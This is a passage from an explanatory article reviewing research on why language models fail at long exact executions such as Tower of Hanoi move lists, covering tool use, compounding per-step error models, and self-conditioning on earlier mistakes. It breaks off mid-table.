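Opus and Lawsen also asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in Lua that prints the solution, instead of listing every move themselves. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with responses under 5,000 tokens. The full list of 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. They don't give the number of trials, and they concede in a footnote that there were too few for a statistically strong result.

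It would have been more surprising if the models had failed. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so a model may be reproducing a program that appeared many times in its training data, and a program for 15 disks is no harder to write than one for three.

The models in the Apple study also collapsed when the prompt included the algorithm, so not knowing the algorithm doesn't explain their failure. Asking a model to write a program doesn't test the execution that went wrong, because a computer runs the program.

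This is why Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools, which makes sense for a test of execution. But a test without tools gives less support to their broader conclusion that the models lack generalizable reasoning, because writing a program that works at every size is one way to generalize, provided the model hasn't just memorized the program.

A program is more informative when the puzzle is less familiar. For Khan and colleagues' River Crossing puzzles with two to five pairs, GPT-4o and o4-mini typically wrote breadth-first searches, which find every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until they reach the goal. Khan and colleagues' three-pair version used a boat that holds three, which makes it easier than Apple's.

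A full search was feasible for 20 pairs, but GPT-4o decided it wasn't and turned to its faulty plan. Khan and colleagues agree with GPT-4o that the search was infeasible. Efimova shows that a solver can track only how many actors and agents are on each bank and add the names back afterward. This leaves just 122 legal positions for 20 pairs. Even with an interpreter, a model has to find a good way to represent the problem, and GPT-4o didn't find one.

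Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a more systematic test of tools on all four Apple puzzles, comparing reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. They used three setups:

- The model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it.
- The model writes a program in pseudocode and then works through it itself.
- The model writes part of the answer and leaves notes on a scratchpad. The next call sees the notes and the instructions but not the earlier conversation.

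Song and colleagues report that with suitable tools the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones at every level of difficulty. The reasoning models also improved greatly on River Crossing and Blocks World, though both kinds of model failed on some of the same problems even with tools. These results are good evidence that reasoning training helps a model use tools, but weaker evidence about execution, because in the first setup the interpreter produces the moves. The researchers also kept Apple's boat sizes, so any River Crossing puzzle with six or more pairs would still have been impossible.

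*The Deterministic Horizon*, a later paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that on tasks where one wrong step ruins the answer, leading models become less accurate as their written working gets longer. It argues that models need to delegate the work to tools beyond a threshold of roughly 19 to 31 steps. That range can't apply to every task, since models without tools have solved towers that take about 100 moves and a River Crossing puzzle that takes 197. The number of steps a model can manage probably depends on how much it has to keep track of at each one.

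## Do later models still fail on long exact executions?

Models newer than the ones Apple tested still fail on long executions when they have no tools, although the best of them get further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. It is hard to say how much further, because few of the newer tests can be compared disk by disk with Apple's, and nobody seems to have published Tower of Hanoi results for the frontier models of late 2026.

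### Nine puzzles, six models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of the four Apple used. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (which Apple had also tested), GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. The prompts gave the rules and the answer format but no method for solving the puzzles. The models had no tools, and a program checked every answer.

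Each puzzle had five levels of increasing difficulty, and some had a sixth. The table covers the eight puzzles whose results the paper describes level by level. It omits the ninth, cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum.

| Puzzle | What grows | Where the models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | weaker models at level 3; all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 at level 4 |
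| Water jugs | jug sizes, target amount | all but Gemini 3 Pro at level 4; all at level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | true-or-false variables, conditions on them | most from level 3; GPT-5 Pro passed through level 6 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers | several at level 2; all by levels 5 to 6 |
| Graph coloring | points, links between them | most at levels 4 to 5 |
| River Crossing | couples, relative to boat size | most, often, from level 2; Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up |
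| Rubik's Cube | length of the scramble | some from level 4; all but DeepSeek V3.2 at level 6 |
| Sudoku | empty cells | all but Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro at level 1; all above it |

GPT-5 Pro did best overall, passing about 80% of its tests, and Gemini 3 Pro passed more than 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on the harder puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2's results varied widely. The ranking was different on the Tower of Hanoi, where DeepSeek passed level 4 and GPT-5 Pro did not.

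Utsho and colleagues describe the failures as abrupt, with the steepest average drop between levels 3 and 4. That fits the water jug results, where five of the six models went from passing to failing in a single level. It doesn't fit Sudoku, where the models had little success to begin with, or Rubik's Cube, where the failures were spread over several levels. With five or six levels per puzzle, even a fairly gradual decline can look abrupt.

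They also treat an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of genuine reasoning, but their own formula weakens this inference. If each step is right with probability p, a solution of L steps succeeds with probability of about pᴸ, so accuracy would fall steeply on taller towers even for a model that followed the right method and made occasional mistakes.

The scoring does improve on Apple's by separating wrong answers from missing ones. Utsho and colleagues record a "fail" when a complete answer breaks a rule and a "collapse" when a response contains no complete, readable answer. Nearly half of Kimi K2's results were missing answers, compared with almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. An answer can be missing because the model ran out of room or gave up, so the earlier doubts about length apply to much of Kimi K2's record but hardly at all to GPT-5 Pro's. The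 distinction helps less for the Tower of Hanoi. Utsho and colleagues say four models "collapsed" at level 4, but they use the word loosely in places, so the models may have written wrong moves or no answer at all.

A test that increased task length in smaller increments found a smoother decline. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model received two numbers and a list of arithmetic instructions, such as dividing the fourth value by the second. The lists ranged from 5 to 95 steps, in increments of ten. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Six models, including Kimi K2.5, lost more than 55 percentage points. Some models may still have dropped sharply at a particular length, since averaging across models can hide such drops.

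The output limit probably explains little of this decline. The models could write 32,768 tokens, and when a response hit that limit without a correct answer, the researchers reran it with the longest context the model supported. Some of the errors are probably arithmetic mistakes, since the result of a long chain of multiplications and divisions had to be correct to three decimal places. But average accuracy was also about 24 points lower when a step could use values from up to seven steps earlier than when it used only the latest value. The operations were no harder, which suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

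### Smaller models, smaller towers

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, including Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to eight disks. It left out any puzzle whose solution wouldn't fit in a model's output. Most open-weight models did well up to five disks and failed completely at six or more, even though six disks take only 63 moves. They failed at fewer disks than the models in the Apple study, but many of them are very small, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models have become worse.

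The drop was extremely sharp for some models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 33.33% over six variations of the puzzle (probably the six tower sizes), with a standard deviation of 47.14 points. These figures are possible only if the model always solved two of the variations and never solved the other four.

The test's design makes such a pattern more likely. Srivastava and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and by their count the puzzle has only 48 distinct versions. A model that makes a mistake on a given tower will tend to repeat it in every run, so its accuracy at that size will be zero. The small count also weakens the paper's claim that fresh puzzles rule out memorization, because that claim depends on each task having more than 10¹⁵ possible instances.

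The paper illustrates the failures with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. By its account, the version without thinking makes 22 correct moves, then puts disk 5 on a peg that holds smaller disks. It writes 40 more moves without correcting the error and declares the tower complete at move 63. The thinking version makes 89 correct moves, then stops to check whether its solution is the shortest. It uses 2,400 tokens on three alternatives, loses track of the disks and never recovers. Seven of its eight attempts to correct itself introduce new errors. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the thinking model fails later and that overthinking makes it lose track.

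The printed moves don't fit this account. In the shortest solution, disk i first moves at move 2ⁱ⁻¹ and then every 2ⁱ moves. Disk 5 should therefore have moved at move 16, and move 23 should move disk 1. The largest disk should move at move 64, yet the thinking model's written position after move 90 still has it on the starting peg. Move 90 shifts disk 4 when it should shift disk 2. Something had gone wrong before the long deliberation began, so overthinking can't have been the original mistake. The case illustrates losing track of the disks, but it is poor evidence about when or why that happens.

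Average scores on this puzzle were no higher with thinking. The ordinary version of Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model solved 48.5% of the towers, using about 1,000 tokens per answer. The thinking version solved 38.5%, using about 6,200. A quarter of the thinking version's answers didn't follow the required format, so some of its failures may be missing answers rather than wrong moves. The two smaller models from the case study scored 35.8% without thinking and 31.0% with it, but both averaged more than 6,000 tokens per answer, so the non-thinking version evidently wrote long workings too.

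GPT-5 ranks first on *BeyondBench* partly because it can use tools. Without them, its accuracy across all the tasks fell by about 17%, and the accuracy of GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, fell by about 44%.

### The frontier models of 2026

The closest published test of newer frontier models uses a logic task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and a model the paper calls Sol 5.6, both with high reasoning effort.

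The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is true when three particular inputs, out of twelve, are all on. Each row of data gives the inputs, which terms are switched on, and whether an odd or even number of those terms are true. From the terms found so far and 32 rows, the model has to name the next term. To do so, it works out whether each known term is true in each row, cancels the known terms' effect on the odd-or-even result, and looks for the three inputs that explain what is left.

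The task consists of many easy steps. About half of the known terms are switched on in each row, so 127 known terms require about 2,000 small evaluations and 255 require about 4,000. Random guessing would succeed once in 220 tries. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known terms | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
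| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

These results are strong evidence that frontier models of 2026 can still fail almost completely on a long computation they know how to do. Their success with code shows that they understood the task and could write a correct procedure for it. The researchers tested nothing between 15 and 127 known terms, so the results don't show where the collapse begins or how abrupt it is.

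Koplow and colleagues also ran a control on two small Qwen3 thinking models. After a model had solved a step by running code, they left the working program in its context, switched off code execution and gave it the data for the next step. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise. This closely resembles Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't prevent the collapse.

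None of this settles how Opus 4.8, Sol 5.6 or their successors would do on the Tower of Hanoi, because the puzzle's solution is regular and well known, whereas Koplow and colleagues generated their formulas at random.

### How far has the collapse moved?

Only the nine-puzzle study compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer frontier models on the same towers. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed a level that Claude failed. Higher levels have more disks, so the newer models solved towers with at least one more disk, which takes about twice as many moves. The paper's text doesn't give the number of disks at each level, so the gain could be larger.

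Counting disks also makes progress look small. A model that could execute ten times as many moves as before would manage only about three more disks. A better test would lengthen the answer without adding disks, as *A model of errors in transformers* did. That paper also shuffled the disks' labels, so a memorized list of moves would be useless. Sinha and colleagues get similarly fine control over length by having models keep a running sum.

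Newer models can output enough tokens for a much longer test. GPT-6 Astra's output limit fits the full list of moves for thirteen disks, with about 46,000 tokens left for thinking.

No published result shows a model solving every tower that fits within its output limit. GPT-5 Pro passed every satisfiability level that Utsho and colleagues describe, but it might still fail on a larger instance. Satisfiability answers are also short, with one value for each variable, so even a perfect record wouldn't show that the model can write out thousands of moves without a mistake.

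## How can a small error rate per step produce a sudden collapse?

If a model gets every move right with the same high probability, its chance of finishing the Tower of Hanoi roughly squares with each extra disk. A success rate of 77% falls to 60%, then 36%, 13% and 2%. A small, constant step error rate (the probability that a single step is wrong) can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse. This explains the general shape of the collapse but not the details of the Apple results. Given how early the models failed on large towers, they did better on small ones than a constant error rate would predict, so their step error rate must have been higher, on average, on the large towers.

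### Multiplying small risks

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened at earlier steps, and can't repair a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability p², three with probability p³, and t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues use this to calculate the horizon length H, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and solving for H gives

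H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The horizon, meaning the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, is about 0.69 divided by the step error rate. A model that errs once in 100 steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that errs once in 1,000 steps has a horizon of 693. Sinha and colleagues stress the optimistic implication that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible in a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

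Each added disk roughly squares the chance of success because it slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If n disks take L moves, n + 1 disks take 2L + 1, so success falls from pᴸ to p × (pᴸ)², where p is the chance of getting each move right. With p = 0.999, a model finishes eight disks 77% of the time, nine disks 60%, ten disks 36%, eleven disks 13% and twelve disks 2%. To finish twenty disks half the time, it would have to average only about one mistake per 1.5 million moves.

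How sudden the drop looks depends on how the test increases the number of steps. For any per-step accuracy p close to 1, success falls from 90% to 10% as the number of steps grows about 22-fold. The decline looks gradual in a test that adds ten steps at a time, but on the Tower of Hanoi it happens within four or five added disks, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, used this argument against language models in general in 2023, before the Apple study. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on one of his talks, records the argument that if each token has probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent,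 and no error can be repaired.

The assumption that errors can't be repaired is doubtful for ordinary writing, where a model can notice a slip and correct it. It holds in the Apple test because one wrong move in the final list fails the whole answer. A reasoning model can still correct slips in its thinking before it writes the list, which lowers the list's error rate per step.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made a similar argument that allows for lucky recoveries. They had tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a standard programming problem, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero as the problems grew. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and b the largest chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again by accident. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

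sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + b(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers runs that were right and stayed right, and the second covers runs that were wrong and recovered. The upper bound on the probability of success falls exponentially toward b/(b + ε). If runs never recover, b is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### Why a constant error rate doesn't fit

The Apple results give two estimates of p that differ. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100. If the error rate is constant and almost every attempt fails, the average position of the first mistake is 1/(1 − p), so p is about 0.99. At that p, the model would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk tower 0.99³¹, or 73%, of the time. But Shojaee and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy with five disks. A model with a true success rate of 73% would get at least 24 out of 25 attempts right less than 1% of the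 time.

The mismatch doesn't depend much on whether "around move 100" is the average position or the median. If it is the median, p is about 0.993 and the predicted success at five disks is 81%, which is still too low. The mismatch is larger with the eight-disk results, where first mistakes around move 45 would put p at about 0.98 and success at five disks at only about 50%.

Either the models made more mistakes from the start on large towers, or their error rate rose as they went. Averages can't show which happened. Abandoned attempts may also contribute.

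Chance explains one result that surprised Shojaee and colleagues. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models apply their methods inconsistently. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 39% of attempts fail within the first 50 moves and 37% get past move 100, so a model will sometimes fail earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

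*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* applies the constant-rate formula to all four Apple puzzles, with an error rate of 5% as its example. It concludes that the Tower of Hanoi is effectively unsolvable from five disks upward, which the near-perfect scores at five disks contradict. It also argues that the formula gives an upper limit on success, because in practice one error makes the next more likely. But in exact execution an attempt has already failed by the time a second error occurs. What counts is the chance hᵢ of a mistake at step i when all earlier steps were right, and the general formula is

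task accuracy = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

The success rate can be higher than the constant-rate formula predicts if mistakes cluster in certain attempts. If every attempt has a 1% error rate per step, 37% of 100-step attempts are flawless. If half the attempts have a 2% error rate per step and the other half have no errors, the average error rate is the same, but 57% of attempts are flawless.

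Steps can also differ in difficulty. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) prefer a model in which most tokens are nearly certain and errors concentrate on a few difficult ones. They argue that the steep declines often cited as evidence of compounding errors, including those Dziri and colleagues found, depend mainly on task structure, not the number of tokens.

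A long text can stay coherent if the number of difficult tokens grows slowly. In the Tower of Hanoi, difficult moves can multiply quickly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves that each existing disk makes. If a model has trouble with disk 3, for example, it must make twice as many difficult moves when one disk is added.

In the Tower of Hanoi, errors don't seem to be concentrated in a few steps. *LEAD* tested OpenAI's o4-mini one step at a time, with the strategy in the prompt, and found no step with an error rate above 8% on towers of up to twelve disks. In Checker Jumping, the same model got some steps wrong more than half the time.

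### Taking chance out of the output

Some of the mistakes could come from random sampling. At temperature 1, a model that gives the right token a probability of 99.99% still picks a wrong one once in 10,000 tokens on average. It would write the roughly 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk move list without a wrong pick only 77% of the time.

To test whether sampling causes the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the likeliest token. It collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it had solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, where it had reached 44.1% accuracy with sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and slightly delays it.

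The conclusion about the main cause is sound. If the right token had always been the most likely, the model would have solved the puzzle at temperature zero. It failed, so at some point in its thinking or its answer, it must have given a wrong token the highest probability.

The evidence that sampling helps is much weaker. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time it receives the same prompt, and each tower size has only one standard prompt, so twenty-five attempts provide little more information than one. A single attempt fails more than four times out of five if its chance of success is 18.2%, and more than half the time if its chance is 44.1%.

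Temperature zero also leaves systematic errors in place. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, for example, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 checksum, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers from one call to the next. At temperature zero with one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a checksum (62%) got it right. The constant-rate formula would predict 14% with a step accuracy of 99%.

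In Pai and Xian's experiments, seven long runs skipped exactly the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 in the procedure. Independent slips would have been scattered across the procedure. This suggests that a model can be very reliable at most steps and still tend to go wrong at a particular place.

Errors can also look random across inputs even when the same input always produces the same error. A calculator with a few wrong entries in its multiplication table makes the same mistake every time it gets the same problem, but its failures seem random to someone who tries many different problems. A model at temperature zero could fail in the same way.

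### Small errors that add up

Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind build on this kind of error in *A model of errors in transformers*. The paper concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences a language model's next one. When adding two long numbers, for instance, each step depends on only two digits and a carry, and the model should ignore everything else. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that each irrelevant token still has a slight influence, and that these influences add up in a long context.

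They turn this idea into a formula with four assumptions:

1. For a given prompt, the model behaves like a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes a mistake.
2. The gap between the two networks' outputs is an error vector, and the model writes a wrong token when the length of this vector exceeds a threshold τ.
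3. The largest error vector in an answer has q components. Across different inputs, each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
4. The variance grows with the length c of the task as v = σ²c^(2α).

The value of α depends on how the small errors combine. It is ½ if they are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and 1 if they are all in the same direction, because they add up fully. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, arguing that the same errors recur when the context is made of the same few symbols.

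The threshold explains why models complete short tasks almost perfectly. Each time the model writes a token, it rounds its internal result to one of a limited set of symbols, which removes any error too small to change which symbol it picks.

An answer is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². With r defined as qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

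Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. Only r and q need fitting to the data. Raju and Netrapalli interpret r as a noise rate and q as the number of plausible wrong directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When α is 1, the average squared error reaches the squared threshold at c = 1/√r, so accuracy drops around that length.

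The formula is simplest for q = 2, where it becomes

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The table applies the same values to whole towers and compares the results with those for a constant error rate of 1%.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate of 1% | Threshold formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
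| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

The threshold formula can account for both near-perfect accuracy at five disks and first mistakes around move 100 at ten disks. With these values, only 2% of attempts fail in the first 50 moves, and half have failed by about move 120. Accuracy drops from 90% to 10% with the addition of just over two disks, half as many as with a constant error rate. The formula doesn't explain why first mistakes came earlier with eight disks than with ten, unless r differs between the two.

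On very long tasks, accuracy falls more slowly under the threshold formula than under a constant error rate. For small y, γ(x, y) is approximately yˣ/x, so accuracy at large c is proportional to (c^(−2α))^(q/2) = c^(−αq). The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2αq, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with −αq. With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length of a very long task divides accuracy by four instead of squaring it, as a constant error rate would. The Apple study could not have detected the difference, because success rates of 1% and 0.003% would both usually produce no successes in 25 attempts.

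### Testing the formula

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks with about 200,000 different prompts, usually 200 for each model and length. The tasks were the Tower of Hanoi, reversing a list, applying a chain of small linear formulas, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, multiplying by 7,869, and three forms of addition.

Their Hanoi prompt used the binary rule and shuffled labels described earlier and also specified where each disk goes. The smallest disk cycles through the pegs in the order 0, 2, 1, the next smallest in the order 0, 1, 2, and the order keeps alternating with each larger disk.

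Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The rightmost 1 is in the third position from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. In the example prompt, that disk is labeled 8. It went from peg 0 to peg 2 on move 4, so it now goes to peg 1, and the model has to write `(8, 2, 1)`. This takes no search or planning, but the model has to convert the number correctly, look up the label and find where it left the disk eight moves earlier.

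The formula matched the drop in accuracy for all three models, with fitted values of q between 3.0 and 3.4. According to the fit, accuracy falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini Flash and 130 for Gemini Pro.

DeepSeek-R1's result is surprisingly low. With the same parameters, the formula predicts about 0.2% accuracy at 255 moves, but the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers in the Apple study, which take at least 255 moves. This doesn't contradict the formula, because the two tests used different prompts and tower heights. The gap suggests that following an unfamiliar rule with shuffled labels is harder for the model than writing out the standard solution, perhaps because it partly remembers that solution.

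The formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on plain addition. It assumes that one small network describes the model's behavior at every length, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model broke this assumption by using different methods for numbers of different lengths. To test this, they told the model to split the numbers into lists of digits and add them pair by pair, and the formula then fitted. This supports their explanation, although the fitted q was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of wrong directions.

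They also tried to reduce the errors by making the relevant digits easier to find. For multiplication, a new prompt had the model treat each number as a polynomial and label each digit by its place. To multiply 34 by 25, for example, the model writes P0 = 4, P1 = 3, Q0 = 5 and Q1 = 2. It then computes 20 for the ones, 23 for the tens and 6 for the hundreds, and carries to get 850.

With these labels, Gemini Flash did better than Gemini Pro did with the ordinary prompt. Flash's fitted noise rate r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which makes the length at which accuracy drops about 2.4 times longer. Labels should help if the model fails because it attends to the wrong digits. But the new prompt also required the model to write out more intermediate results and to check twice that it hadn't omitted or repeated any digits, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

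### What a good fit leaves open

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can be consistent with a constant, falling or rising error rate, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained agents' success rates with a constant error rate, and later concluded that the rate declines during a task. An apparent decline may only mean that the longer tasks an agent completes tend to be easy ones.

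The Hanoi test of Raju and Netrapalli avoids much of this problem because it varies the number of moves within one task. If the error rate were constant within each attempt, even if it differed between attempts, accuracy would fall most steeply at first as the number of moves grew. Instead, the measured accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops, which is good evidence that the error rate rises with the length of the task.

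The fit is much weaker evidence that attention is the reason. A model might also make more mistakes because its thinking already contains mistakes, or because it takes shortcuts when a prompt asks for a long list. Raju and Netrapalli inferred the errors in attention from the models' answers rather than measuring them inside the models. Their data also can't establish whether the small errors add up or partly cancel, because setting α to ½ fits as well as setting it to 1. They chose 1 because it gives smaller values of q that are easier to interpret.

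Repeating the same prompts would be a more direct test. If the input determines whether the error passes the threshold, a prompt that fails once should usually fail again. At a length where accuracy is 50%, two attempts at the same prompt would then both succeed nearly 50% of the time, compared with 25% if the attempts were independent, each with a 50% chance of success. Raju and Netrapalli used a different prompt each time, so we can't make this comparison with their results.

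## Do mistakes become more likely as an execution goes on?

Mistakes become more likely as many long tasks go on, for at least two reasons. Models handle a long history less well than a short one, and many make more mistakes once the history contains their own earlier mistakes, which is called self-conditioning. Self-conditioning can't explain the first wrong move in a list, because every move before it is right. It can contribute to the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi only through mistakes that a model makes in its thinking before it writes the answer.

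### Keeping a running sum

A September 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, later published in revised form at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, tested execution alone by giving the model all the knowledge and planning it needed. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model is told which word or words to use. It looks up their values, adds them to the total so far and replies with the new total.

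In the sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The table shows three turns in which a model makes one mistake.

| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's total | Is this turn right? | Is the task still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | yes | yes |
| 2 | coach | 57 | 67 | no | no |
| 3 | doubt | −7 | 3 | yes | no |

On turn 3, the model correctly subtracts 64 from its own wrong total. Sinha and colleagues count that turn as right because turn accuracy measures only whether the model updated its previous total correctly. Task accuracy requires every turn to be right.

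The test covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and were not allowed to think. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which means it averaged at least one mistake in about 22 turns. In both families, larger models lasted longer.

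A few of the failures occur because the test counts badly formatted answers as errors. Qwen3-8B produced many of these because it tried to do the addition inside the answer, writing things like "39 + 51 = 90". Sinha and colleagues report that around 10% of the other models' answers were badly formatted, and conclude that formatting isn't the main problem.

The individual operations aren't the main problem either. The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they had to look up the values as well.

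How fast errors grow depends heavily on what the model has to track. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B process a 400-step ledger with thinking turned off and scored each part of the job separately. The model made no errors in numbering the records across 8,000 steps, but its error rate in flagging records it had already seen rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second.

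Much of that rise came from the steps getting harder. The model was no worse in the second half at spotting records repeated after 5 or 40 steps. But it missed records repeated after 150 or 300 steps, and those repeats could only occur late in the ledger. It also mistook new records for old ones more often as the number of old ones grew.

### Planting mistakes in the history

In the running-sum test, turn accuracy also falls as the turns go by. This could be because the history gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer is right, the length of the history must cause the drop. If accuracy falls further as the fraction of wrong answers rises,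 the mistakes must cause the further drop, since the length stays the same.

They found both effects. Increasing model size largely eliminated the first. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still dropped as more errors were planted, so increasing size didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

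Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from how models are trained. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context. This lets it learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, but it also makes another wrong sum more likely when the conversation is already full of them.

The experiment is convincing because the researchers chose where the mistakes went. If they had only compared runs with many mistakes to runs with few, harder numbers in the error-prone runs might have explained the difference.

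But it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, because task accuracy depends only on when the first mistake comes. Serval also looked only at steps with an error-free history and found that recognition errors still became more common in the second half. On one machine, they went from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, which is suggestive but based on very few errors.

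A model can also carry an old mistake forward without making new ones. When Serval made one of the model's record numbers ten too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues would count every later turn as correct but the task as failed.

### Does thinking protect a model from its mistakes?

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the pattern in the context. They also suggest that removing the thinking from earlier turns, which the software does, may help the model approach each turn afresh.

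They also noticed that the models' thinking didn't refer to earlier answers. If the models didn't use those answers, they must have added up all the earlier words again, which was possible because the words were still in the context. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of turn accuracy, which counts a correct total as an error if it follows a wrong one. Either the models did use their last answer, or the team scored this experiment differently.

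Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step, but the models still self-conditioned. In that test, the earlier reasoning stayed in the history because the models stopped reasoning when it was removed.

Removing earlier thinking can also do harm. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiments, gpt-oss-120b could carry its four numbers through 196 tool calls only if its reasoning from earlier calls stayed in its context. When the same text was moved into the model's visible messages, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Removing earlier thinking may do less harm in the running-sum task because the latest answer contains everything the model needs for the next turn.

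The strongest evidence that thinking only partly protects models from the effect of earlier mistakes comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. The table shows the results on ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

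| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
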